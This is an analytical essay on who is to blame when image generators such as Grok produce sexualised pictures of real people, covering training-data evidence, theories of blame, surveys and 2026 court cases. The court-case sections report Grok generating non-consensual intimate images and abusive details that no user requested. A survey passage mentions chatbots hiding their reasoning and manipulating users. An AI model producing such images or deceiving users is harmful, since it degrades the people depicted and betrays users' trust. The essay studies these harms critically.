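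A model can produce a likeness of someone without copying a particular photograph. When Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an entirely recognisable one that was not a near copy of any training image. The model had presumably learned his face from many photographs. The picture is good evidence that the training data included photographs of Obama, but it can't be used to identify any of them.

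An output may resemble a private person even if the model's original training data contained no pictures of her. A user may have supplied a photograph, as in the Grok edits, and Stable Diffusion also accepts an image as a starting point. Someone may have fine-tuned an open-weight model on pictures of her. The resemblance may also be a coincidence. If one generated face in 100,000 would pass for hers, a service that generates three million faces will produce about 30 lookalikes.

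The company's record of the request can show whether the user uploaded a photograph. Experts could also ask the same version of the model for ordinary portraits of her by name, without a photograph, and mix these with portraits generated from other names. If people who know her can reliably pick out her portraits, the model has very probably learned her face. If they can't, its developer may still have trained on her photographs, because many pictures online have no name attached.

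Even a positive result would not settle the main allegation of the abuse survivor who sued xAI in August 2026, because a model could have learned her face from ordinary photographs. An output that repeats a photograph's incidental details, such as the folds of a curtain or the way the frame cuts off a chair, is better evidence that the model memorised that photograph, provided that no user uploaded it.

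### Records, file matching and membership tests

The developer's own records are potentially the best evidence. Complete records would list every file the company downloaded, what its filters removed and which remaining files it used to train each model. They would also cover fine-tuning and any user uploads that the company trained on. Without records like these, no one could refute a claim with much confidence, but developers tend to keep them private. GEMA complained that OpenAI treated information about its training data as a trade secret, and the Munich court issued two confidentiality orders during the case.

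If the collection still exists, investigators can search it for digital fingerprints of the person's photographs, as child-protection organisations did with LAION-5B. A verified match proves that the image was in the collection, but not that a particular model trained on it, because the developer may have used only part of the collection or filtered it before training. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the image was never there, since cropping or editing can change a fingerprint and the developer may already have deleted some files.

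Experts without access to the training data can try a membership test, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular item was in that data. For text, one common measure is perplexity. If a model gives every word in a passage the probability *q*, its perplexity is 1 ÷ *q*, so a probability of 0.5 gives 2 and near-certainty gives a value close to 1. LG München I mentions perplexity as a way to detect memorisation when the training data is unknown. For a diffusion model, a test can compare how accurately the model removes noise from the photograph in question and from similar photographs that were not in its training data.

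Such tests can miss material that was in the training data and wrongly flag material that was not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test flags 20% of the photographs that were in the data and 1% of those that were not. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a photograph was in the data by 20. This raises a probability of 50% to 95%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 2%. A negative result lowers a probability of 50% only to 45%, so it is weak evidence that the photograph was not in the data.

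Testing many photographs helps. If a woman has posted 200 and none were in the training data, the test will flag about two by mistake. If all of them were, it will flag about 40, far more than chance would produce. But if the developer trained on only ten, the test will flag about four, and it would flag at least that many about one time in seven even if none had been used.

The real error rates are probably highest for the people most likely to need such a test. Most photographs of private individuals have few copies online, and a photograph that appeared only a few times in training changes the weights very little.

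Experts also have to measure error rates on the model in question, using photographs that cannot have been in its training data. Photographs taken after training ended qualify, but they may show newer fashions or come from newer phones, and the test may respond to those differences rather than to whether a photograph was in the training data. Pictures that the same woman took on the same days and never posted would make a better comparison.

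## What makes a developer or a user blameworthy

Complete records of a model's training could prove that a developer used a particular photograph, but not who deserves blame for a harmful picture. People can cause harm without being at fault, and they can also be to blame for harm that someone else carried out. Philosophers have long argued over such cases, and developers, users and victims now rely on the same arguments, usually without naming them.

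### Control and knowledge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, and most later accounts keep some version of both excuses. To be responsible for an outcome, a person must have contributed to it, had some control over what she did, and known, or been in a position to know, what might result. A driver who hits a fence during his first ever seizure is excused because he had no control over the car, and a host who serves contaminated food is excused if nobody could have detected the contamination.

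People can lose these excuses through their own earlier choices. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but he had it when he started drinking. A doctor who skips compulsory training on a drug cannot plead ignorance of its dangers. Philosophers call this tracing, and it matters for developers because no employee is present when a picture appears, and the developer may have made its decisions about data, testing and release months earlier.

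A person is blameworthy for an outcome only if they are responsible for it and also did something wrong or failed in a duty. A surgeon is responsible for a scar but deserves no blame for it if she had good reason to operate.

### The principles behind each side's case

People who trace an output to its training data rely on causal contribution. *Causation and Liability* sets out the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that if a man freely and knowingly injures himself, another person whose behaviour was causally irrelevant to the injury need not compensate him. By the same reasoning, a company whose model played no part in making a picture owes the victim nothing for it, however careless the company is in general.

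A person can contribute to an outcome without being to blame for it. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with a candidate for a city council seat in Kentucky who tied with his rival at 669 votes. His wife had run out of time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her. Many people contribute to a generated picture in this way, including whoever took the original photograph.

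X's warning to users relies on a different principle, that another person's free choice comes between the company and the harm. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to single out free and deliberate human acts as causes. If someone burns down a barn, we blame the arsonist and not the shop that sold the matches. But sometimes the earlier person should have guarded against the later choice. A caretaker who leaves a school unlocked overnight can hardly use the burglar's free choice as an excuse, since the lock was there to keep burglars out. Companies likewise build refusals and filters because some users will choose to ask for harmful things.

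That reply depends on foreseeability. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care against a risk she should have foreseen, even if she never thought about it and meant no harm. Carro and Lagnado distinguish between foreseeing that a model could help someone attack banks and foreseeing one particular attack. Negligence usually requires only that the general risk be foreseeable. A landowner who leaves a well uncovered, for example, doesn't have to predict which child will fall in to be negligent. Similarly, a developer that lets strangers edit photographs of each other doesn't have to foresee any particular victim.

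Complicity covers people who help with someone else's wrong. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes a British statute of 1861 under which anyone who aids or abets an offence can face the same punishment as the main offender, though he argues for abandoning accomplice liability. In ordinary moral thinking, complicity requires some knowledge of what the other person is doing. A petrol station attendant who sells fuel to a bank robber is not complicit unless he knows about the robbery. Employees of an AI company do not usually read a request before the model answers it, so the company comes closest to complicity when it learns of an abusive account and leaves it open. A developer that releases only an open-weight model has less chance to learn of abuse because it cannot store users' requests, as *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026),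 a study of German law, points out.

The remaining principle assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The useful comparison is between those who might actually take precautions, because a rule that depends on the goodwill of people who intend harm won't prevent much. Without that limit, the principle would always assign the duty to the user, who could prevent an abusive picture at no cost by not asking for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 2,000 abusive requests a month, and that checking every finished picture costs $20,000 a month and stops 90% of the abusive ones. The company then pays about $11 for each abusive picture it stops. The people in the photographs could protect themselves only by removing every picture of themselves from the internet.

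This principle was meant for allocating costs, and being able to prevent something cheaply is not in itself a fault. A person becomes blameworthy when they could and should have prevented the harm but did not. The Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory, makes a similar claim about ordinary judgements. In this model, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, blame for unintended harm depends on whether a person was obliged and able to prevent it.

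### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Some philosophers think that generative models can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The best-known argument comes from Andreas Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), written long before today's chatbots. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines, including those based on neural networks, cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

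One reply is that a company can predict how often its model will produce forbidden content without predicting each case. If its staff send the model 10,000 abusive requests and get 50 forbidden pictures, the company can expect about 5,000 from a million similar requests, which is enough information to decide whether to release the model. Another reply, known as tracing, bases blame on the earlier decision to release the model. Even if nobody can predict what a system will produce, its developer chooses to release it and can foresee that it may do harm.

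Defenders of the gap can answer that tests cover only the harms somebody thought of. If a careful developer releases a model that causes a kind of harm no reasonable person had imagined, there may be nobody to blame. This seems right, but such a gap is narrow and lasts only until the first cases become known. Sexualised pictures of real people were a familiar problem well before January 2026. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) accepts that it can become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, but denies that the technology eliminates responsibility. Even when nobody deserves blame, a company may owe victims an explanation and help removing the pictures.

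The problem of many hands arises when so many people are involved that each contributes and knows only a little, and no one seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, when writing about public officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

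People can be protected from blame when nobody can prove they knew of a danger. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. Prosecutors charged seven of the ferry company's employees with manslaughter, but the case depended on whether the danger had been obvious to them. Ferries had sailed with open doors before, but communication within the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew about it.

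One common reply is that someone had a duty to set up a system for passing on warnings, and may be to blame even if she never heard one. Another, held by some philosophers, is that a company can itself be responsible, because it makes decisions and can change its procedures. Both replies apply to image models. When several organisations share the work, as with LAION-5B, each can ask what the previous one checked, and the company releasing the product can delay the release until it gets an answer.

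### One picture in four cases

Suppose a service that posts its results publicly turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a nude picture. The user asked either for nudity or only for a new background. Either the model's training data included lawful nude pictures of adults, or the developer had removed them and the model combined what it had learned from other material.

| Principle | In the data, requested | Not in the data, requested | In the data, not requested | Not in the data, not requested |
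|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | User and developer | User and developer, but not through nude training pictures | Mainly the developer, probably through the data | Mainly the developer, through some other part of the system |
| Another person's free choice | Some excuse for the developer, if it took care | The same | No excuse, because nobody chose the harm | The same |
| Foreseeability and negligence | The user knew, and the developer should have expected such requests | The same, if tests or published research gave warning | The developer should have checked for this | Depends on what careful testing would have found |
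| Complicity | Only if the developer knew of the abuse and went on helping | The same | None, because there was no wrongdoer to help | The same |
| Cheapest prevention | The developer, if the user won't refrain | The same, by means other than filtering the data | The developer | The developer, by checking finished pictures |

If the user asked for the nude picture, he is to blame for it, whatever the training data contained. He knew what he was asking for, and few users know what is in a training set. The developer's blame depends on how well it prepared for such requests, and filtering the data is only one precaution. Stability AI's strict filter made only a small difference when prompts leaned towards sexual content. A developer that removed every nude picture from its data but ignored tests showing that its model could still produce nudity may be more blameworthy than one that kept the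 pictures for a good reason and blocked the abuse.

The same filter made a much bigger difference for prompts that requested nothing sexual, so the training data matter more in those cases. A developer whose model learned from its training data to associate harmless words with nudity chose that data and could have found the problem by testing ordinary prompts. A user who asked for a new background has done nothing wrong, unless he sees the result and passes it on.

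An unwanted picture is closest to an accident when its category was absent from the training data and nobody requested it. The developer had taken a precaution, and careful testing might have found nothing wrong. If so, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the first such picture. The developer still has to find out why it appeared, and will be to blame for the next one if it changes nothing.

The type of content also affects how much the data matter. Some outputs need a specific source in the training data, such as pictures of a private person's face. If a developer left that source in when it could easily have removed it, its choice of data made a large difference to the output, even if a user requested that output. Training on records of abuse remains a separate wrong in all four cases.

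### A missing safeguard or a lying user

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that Grok's image tool appeared to lack safeguards against intimate images, unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. A developer that leaves out a safeguard its competitors use will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable or prevention impossible. The omission adds to its blame for the picture in any of the four cases where the safeguard would have stopped it. In the others, the developer is still at fault for the omission, but no more to blame for the picture. A prompt filter would not have caught the unrequested nude picture, because the prompt was harmless, but a check of the finished picture might have.

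The missing safeguard does not make the user who asked for the picture any less blameworthy. His request would have been wrong even if he knew the service would never refuse. Industry custom does not settle what counts as reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless.

A user who lies, for example by claiming that the woman had agreed to the picture, is more blameworthy, because the lie suggests that he knew he needed her consent. As with the pharmacist and the forged prescription, the lie may also reduce the developer's blame if a careful company would have believed it. But it does not reduce the developer's blame if the service would have made the picture for anyone who asked. None of this depends on whether the training data contained nudity.

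Repeated abuse can count against both the users and the company. *Grok'd*, a report by the research group CIR on posts collected from X on 7 January 2026, found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial proportion of the abuse. These users chose to do it repeatedly, so their blame is hard to dispute. But if much of the abuse came from a small number of accounts, X could also have prevented much of it by acting against them.

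### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Companies that point to a guilty user seem to assume that the more blame he bears, the less they bear. Compensation does work this way. If a victim has lost $100,000, the payments to her should total $100,000, so whatever one defendant pays, another need not.

There is also some reason to think that blame thins out as more people become involved. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility:

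*responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)*

Here *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's act decided the outcome. If a motion passes by five votes to four, each of the five voters in favour is decisive, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If it passes by nine to none, four others would have to switch before any single vote decided the outcome, so each voter's responsibility is 1/5.

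But even on this measure the shares don't add up to a fixed total. They come to 5 in the close vote and 1.8 in the unanimous one. A generated picture is more like the close vote. It would not have existed without the user's request or without the company's model, so the user and the company each score 1.

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that responsibility is a fixed sum divided among the people involved. In his view, other people's involvement does nothing to diminish a person's responsibility. If two vandals push over a statue at the same moment, and either could have done it alone, each is as responsible as if the other had not been there. The case is harder when the statue is so heavy that it takes both of them. Some philosophers think each vandal is then less responsible because he was only part of the cause, but Zimmerman thought this made no difference.

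Even if the first vandal is less responsible in the harder case, that isn't because the second is guilty. A gust of wind with the same force would have reduced the first vandal's responsibility just as much. So a company may argue that its contribution was small or that it took reasonable care, but it can't reduce its blame just by proving that the user was wicked. The idea of a fixed sum to be divided suits damages much better than blame.

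### Whom the public blames

Many surveys can't show whether people think of blame as a fixed sum, because the questions make them treat it as one. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). Before participants read anything about AI, the user's average rank was about 1.8, the developer's about 2.0 and the AI's about 2.2. These averages are close and cover very different cases, from a student who copies a wrong answer to someone who runs a disinformation campaign, but no cases involving sexual images.

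Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for a harm. In one of their four scenarios, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained its model on the upload by default, and the model later reproduced long excerpts for other users. About 40% of the answers here assigned some fault to the AI, compared with under 10% for a scenario in which the AI's advice had not caused the harm. Across all four scenarios, 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once.

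The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the blame again. One participant gave the AI's share to the company, reasoning that "its creator should bear the burden". But in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim. Some of this is arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage rises when one party is removed. In 26 of 95 answers, however, the user or victim received more than this explains. All the participants had university degrees, so real juries may decide differently.

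Carro and Lagnado asked for a separate blame rating, from 0 to 100, for each party, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed sum. Their British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked it to do so, he received an average rating of 87 and the AI 47. When he had asked it only to make money and the system chose the method, he received 50 and the AI 74. As in the four cases above, blame depended heavily on whether the user had requested the harm.

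In another experiment, new participants read that the AI had two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user acted as before.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user when the AI was one system | Blame for the user when the AI was two components |
|---|---|---|
| To hack bank accounts | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 28.2 |

Participants blamed the user who had asked only for money much less when they could also blame another component, even though the questions did not require them to divide up a total. People therefore seem to treat blame as partly a fixed sum, though not for the user who had requested the crime, whose rating did not change significantly.

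Adding the developer had a similar effect. In this version, about 160 participants read that the developer had either released the system even though its tests showed it could attack banks, or skipped the tests. Ratings of the user fell, mostly when he had asked only for money, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants blamed a user who had asked for the hacking more than a developer that had ignored its tests, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. They judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored the tests or skipped them. So the public doesn't see much of a responsibility gap, at least when a story plainly describes what the developer did wrong.

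People may find it harder to decide who is to blame when no one is so clearly at fault. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked chatbot users about manipulative behaviour by chatbots. When a chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that Character.AI users had conflicting views about who is responsible for what its chatbots write.

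How human an AI seems may also affect who gets the blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study in which some participants learned an AI's name, age, height and hobby. People who thought an AI had a more human-like mind tended to blame it more and, when they had to divide the blame, to blame the company less. The researcher warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. The wording of news articles may matter less, since Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on whom readers held responsible.

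### Credit and blame for users

A user who types one sentence into a generative model seems to deserve little credit if it produces a beautiful poem, but plenty of blame if it produces a cruel picture of a classmate. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues defend this difference in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023). They argue that credit requires some effort or talent, whereas recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. Generative AI reduces the effort needed for a good result, but it doesn't make carelessness more excusable.

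*Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, by some of the same researchers, reports an experiment on how 1,802 ordinary people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judge such cases. Participants read about someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model fine-tuned on that person's own earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave the person more credit for a helpful text when the model was fine-tuned than when it was standard. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harmful texts written with AI than for those written without it.

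These results fit the claimed asymmetry, because a person's earlier work raised their credit but generally left their blame unchanged. But the results concern only the user, so they cannot show how much blame people would give the company.

A user can deserve serious blame for what a tool produces even if the tool made the work too easy to deserve credit. The victim of a fake picture suffers the same harm whether someone spent a week forging it or typed a sentence to generate it, and the person who typed the sentence could have foreseen that harm just as well. We may still think worse of the forger, because a week's work shows more determination.

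Companies' terms can contain a similar asymmetry. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) notes that under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces, while xAI claims broad rights. Such terms may affect who pays for a harmful picture, but if blame is not a fixed sum, xAI is no less to blame because a user accepted them.

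## How courts and legislators have divided responsibility

Terms of service can bind a product's users, but a woman can appear in a generated picture without having accepted them, so courts and legislators have to decide what the AI company owes her. Most of those who took up the question in 2026 considered what the company could have prevented, and few considered its model's training data.

### Offlimits v. X.AI and X

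On 4 February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from producing CSAM. When it got no answer, it sued xAI, X Corp. and the Irish company that runs X in Europe. It used a Dutch summary procedure, in which a judge can order urgent measures without a full trial, based on what seems plausible.

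The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed either kind of image. According to Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), they said that Grok had been unable to answer requests for sexual images of minors since 4 January, partly because input filters rejected such prompts, and that xAI had tightened its limits on pictures of real people in revealing clothing on 20 January. They added that only paying subscribers could still generate images through Grok's account on X, so nobody could do it anonymously. At the hearing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

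The companies said that Grok could not produce CSAM, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. The judge, E.A. Messer, found these positions hard to reconcile. Messer also could not see why the January measures covered the website and the version inside X but apparently not the standalone app.

Offlimits also had a counterexample. On 9 March, three days after the lawyers' letter, it gave Grok a photograph of a real person and got back a sexualised video of him, without any check that he had agreed. The companies answered that when they tried the same prompts, the version inside X refused. Messer thought this did not remove the doubt. One refusal is weak evidence because a generator can produce different outputs from the same prompt, and the companies' answer covered only one of the ways to reach Grok.

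The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted a sexualised picture of a girl who it said was about 14, but she was fictional, so nobody could establish her age. Messer left the legal status of the picture open. The companies said they had never tested prompts mentioning an age under 18, because the law forbids it, and that statement counted against them. Thorn had described this obstacle to testing, and a developer can fairly complain about it. But xAI had claimed certainty, which a company can't have without running the test.

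Messer needed a separate legal basis for each kind of image. Digitally undressing a real person without consent breaches the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, because Grok processes the personal data in the person's photograph. An abusive image of a fictional child may contain no personal data, so for those images Messer relied on the Dutch Civil Code, which treats a breach of unwritten standards of proper conduct as a civil wrong.

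The companies also argued, as X had in public, that the user generates the picture and Grok is only the tool. Messer did not need to decide whether they were right. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), in English translation, states that xAI has control over Grok's functions and so is "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images". This justified an order whether or not the companies were liable alongside the users. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, similarly summarises the result as requiring the companies to prevent unlawful outputs even though other people write the prompts.

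The reasoning is close to the principle of cheapest prevention, since it places the duty on whoever is able to act. Messer went a little further and found it plausible that the companies were culpably contributing to a climate of abusive behaviour online. But Offlimits had not asked for damages, so the court never had to divide responsibility for the harm already done between the companies and the users.

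Training data played no part in the decision. The judgment mentions training once, in a background statement that xAI oversees Grok's development, training and maintenance. Offlimits did not have to show what Grok was trained on, and xAI could not have defended itself by proving that its data was clean.

The order forbids xAI to generate or distribute images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to produce or distribute CSAM in the country. The Irish company may not offer Grok on X while xAI breaches either ban. X Corp., which does not serve the Netherlands, may not offer it while xAI breaches the first ban. The second ban does not affect X Corp. because a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over images of fictional people shared elsewhere. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million.

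The ban is strict because it applies to the images themselves and makes no allowance for reasonable effort. If Grok received 1,000 abusive requests a day about Dutch residents and blocked 99.9% of them, xAI would still be in breach on most days. A company in that position has a good reason to remove the feature. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is the winning side's interpretation. The ban's wording protects only Dutch residents, but a company that can't recognise them would have to protect everyone.

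*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) calls this the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content. Jahangir places it alongside *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court held that platforms share responsibility under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in their users' posts. She notes that the platform in that case only hosted other people's posts, while Grok generates the images itself. The Amsterdam judgment does not cite *Russmedia*, and it calls xAI an "internet intermediary", a term usually used for companies that pass on other people's material. That label seems to me the weakest part of the reasoning, but the order would stand without it, because a company that makes the images has at least as much control over them as one that passes them on.

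The order took effect immediately. There are no reports of an appeal.

### Asato v. X.AI

A British case may settle the question that Messer left open, whether the company itself is liable to the person in the picture. Jess Asato publicly criticised Grok on 6 January 2026, and from about 11 January people used it to make sexualised images of her. In June she sued xAI in the High Court in London. The law firm Slaughter and May says this is believed to be the first claim over intimate deepfakes to reach that court, and that nobody had yet tested English privacy and data protection law on the output of a generative model.

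Her first ground is misuse of private information. A claimant has to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against freedom of expression. Her second ground is data protection. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* lists the articles of the UK GDPR that her lawyers rely on. These articles require a company to process personal data fairly and on a lawful basis, take special care with sensitive data, respect people's objections, and build data protection into the design of its systems.

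These duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Asato's lawyers say that xAI was the controller both for the images it published and for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok. Her case, unlike the Amsterdam one, therefore involves training, but she does not need to prove that xAI trained Grok on anything illegal.

Much of the claim depends on Grok's system prompt. Her lawyers allege that it told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed no restrictions on adult sexual content, so Grok complied with requests that other chatbots would refuse. They also allege that xAI weakened earlier filters. American plaintiffs rely on the same line about sexual content, but their version includes an exception for xAI's stated policies, and a court would have to read the two together.

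One disputed output is a video that Grok made from a television interview with Asato. According to the claim, it contained abusive elements that no user had requested. If her lawyers can prove this from the prompt records, xAI will find it hard to blame the user for those elements, because only xAI had any part in choosing how Grok filled in the details.

The company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company had removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. The company argues that reasonable people would see the remaining images as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could have no expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users'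 prompts".

The privacy argument is difficult because we usually think of private information as true, and a picture that nobody believes discloses nothing true about Asato's body. Her solicitor, Lucie Audibert, told Computer Weekly that the case would probably turn on whether a deepfake is an image of the victim at all. She argues that it is when someone makes it look exactly like the victim in order to degrade her. The company's argument is stronger for a crude picture than for a realistic one. But if a court accepted it, a label reading "made with AI" could defeat the claim while doing little to reduce the humiliation.

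Data protection law may suit her better, since information can relate to an identifiable person without being accurate. In Amsterdam nobody disputed that Grok had processed the personal data of the man in the video. The company's reply about prompts covers only the user's decision about what to ask for. xAI decided that Grok would accept photographs of strangers, which requests it would refuse, and where the results would appear. Both the user and xAI may be controllers, since the law allows for more than one.

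Asato replied that xAI "wants to have it both ways". By her account, the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls. The rewriting may matter most, because if xAI supplied some of the words that reached the image model, it did determine part of the content of the prompts that shaped the pictures.

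She is asking for damages and for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images. The order would also require lasting technical measures to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. Removing her from the training data would not be enough to stop Grok from generating images of her, because it would also need a way to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads. xAI says she is not entitled to such an order, and the court has not yet ruled on liability.

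### Whether a generated image is the user's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is another obstacle for American plaintiffs. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a man makes a fake picture on his own computer and posts it on X, his victim can usually sue him but not X. If he has Grok make the picture, the outcome depends on who counts as having provided the picture.

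The statute defines the provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A company can argue that the provider is the user, who chose the photograph and the change he wanted. The system carried out his instruction automatically, as it would for anyone, and nobody at the company saw the request. If courts held a service responsible for everything its software does with a user's material, ordinary photo filters and translation tools might lose the protection too.

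The victim can answer that "in part" is enough. Courts have narrowed those words, because almost every website contributes something to what its users post, if only the layout. In a 2008 ruling on the housing website Roommates.com, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a service loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, which a layout doesn't do. But in a typical Grok case, the uploaded photograph is harmless, the user supplies one sentence, and Grok draws everything that makes the picture unlawful.

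Some outputs are more attributable to the company than others. If a chatbot repeats a defamatory sentence that the user has just typed, the content is plainly the user's. If a user asks for a new background in a photograph and the system returns a nude picture, the user contributed nothing to the nudity. A request to undress someone in a photograph falls between these cases, but I think it is closer to the second, because the user described a result and the model had to produce it. The experiments on composition support this view. A model that draws what was in neither the photograph nor the prompt has added content, whether it learned that content from similar pictures or combined it from separate parts.

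In March 2026, Miller expected the Tennessee teenagers' suit to test Section 230 (*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In the class action, also in California, the rulings reported so far concern only procedure. For example, Law360 reported that the court refused to send the case to Texas.

The argument over Texas is also about responsibility, because it depends on whether X's terms bind the victims. Since November 2024, those terms have required users to sue in a northern Texas district. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports xAI's claim that three of the four plaintiffs clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had no screenshots of the sign-up pages, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms didn't mention future changes. No one alleges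 that the fourth plaintiff is an X user.

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over images that Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that her New York suit broke its terms. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported that the company asked the Texas court in August to let its suit proceed. xAI has also used its terms against a man it accuses of abusing Grok.

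### Defective design

St. Clair's lawyers try to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Grok is a defective product. On this theory, xAI is liable for what it built, just as a carmaker is liable for a fuel tank that catches fire in ordinary collisions, so St. Clair does not ask the court to treat xAI as the publisher of anyone's words.

Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* explains that under New York law, a plaintiff must show that the company marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. The jury also weighs the product's usefulness against its danger. A kitchen knife is dangerous but passes this test because nobody can make one that cuts vegetables but can't cut people.

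The result depends on what the jury compares Grok with. If the alternative were no Grok at all, the company might well win, because photo editing as a whole is useful to millions of people. But the plaintiff can compare Grok with the same product plus a check on finished pictures of real people. The jury then has to weigh only the burden of that check, including the harmless pictures it would block by mistake, against the abuse it would stop. Google and OpenAI had already restricted their own image tools, so it is difficult to call such a design impractical.

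The causation requirement limits these claims, because a plaintiff has to identify a safeguard whose absence made a difference to the picture of her. Stability AI's experience suggests that this may be hard to show for better filtering of the training data when the user asked for sexual content. It is much easier to show for a safeguard that refuses requests to undress people in uploaded photographs. The choice of training data is therefore one design decision among several, and often not the most important.

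These rules developed for physical goods, so a court also has to accept that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the chatbot service Character.AI was a product for such claims and let most of the case proceed. She also declined to classify the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to the fact-checking note *R0028/2026-03-26/C027 — Claim Definition* (2026). She did not find that the design was defective, and her decision does not bind the courts hearing the Grok cases.

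Oregon and Virginia made a related argument when they sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI on 23 November 2026. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", which the companies chose to win users. A design-defect claim can succeed against a company that meant no harm. Virginia's allegation of a deliberate choice for profit is more serious, and to prove it the state will need internal messages and records of who removed which safeguard and why.

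### Laws aimed at users

Legislators can also decide in advance whom to hold responsible, and the user is the least controversial choice. In the United Kingdom, sharing an intimate image without consent, even a fake one, was already an offence. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one. A request can apparently be enough even if the model refuses, so liability depends on what the user did and intended, not on whether the company's safeguards worked.

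The first conviction for the new offence followed in June. Computer Weekly reports that police found the man, who had an earlier conviction, because monitoring software on his phone recorded him looking at other material. They then discovered that he had been uploading pictures of women and a child to an AI platform. Few offenders have such software on their phones. When nobody is monitoring a user, enforcement depends on the company that received the request or on a victim who happens to find the result.

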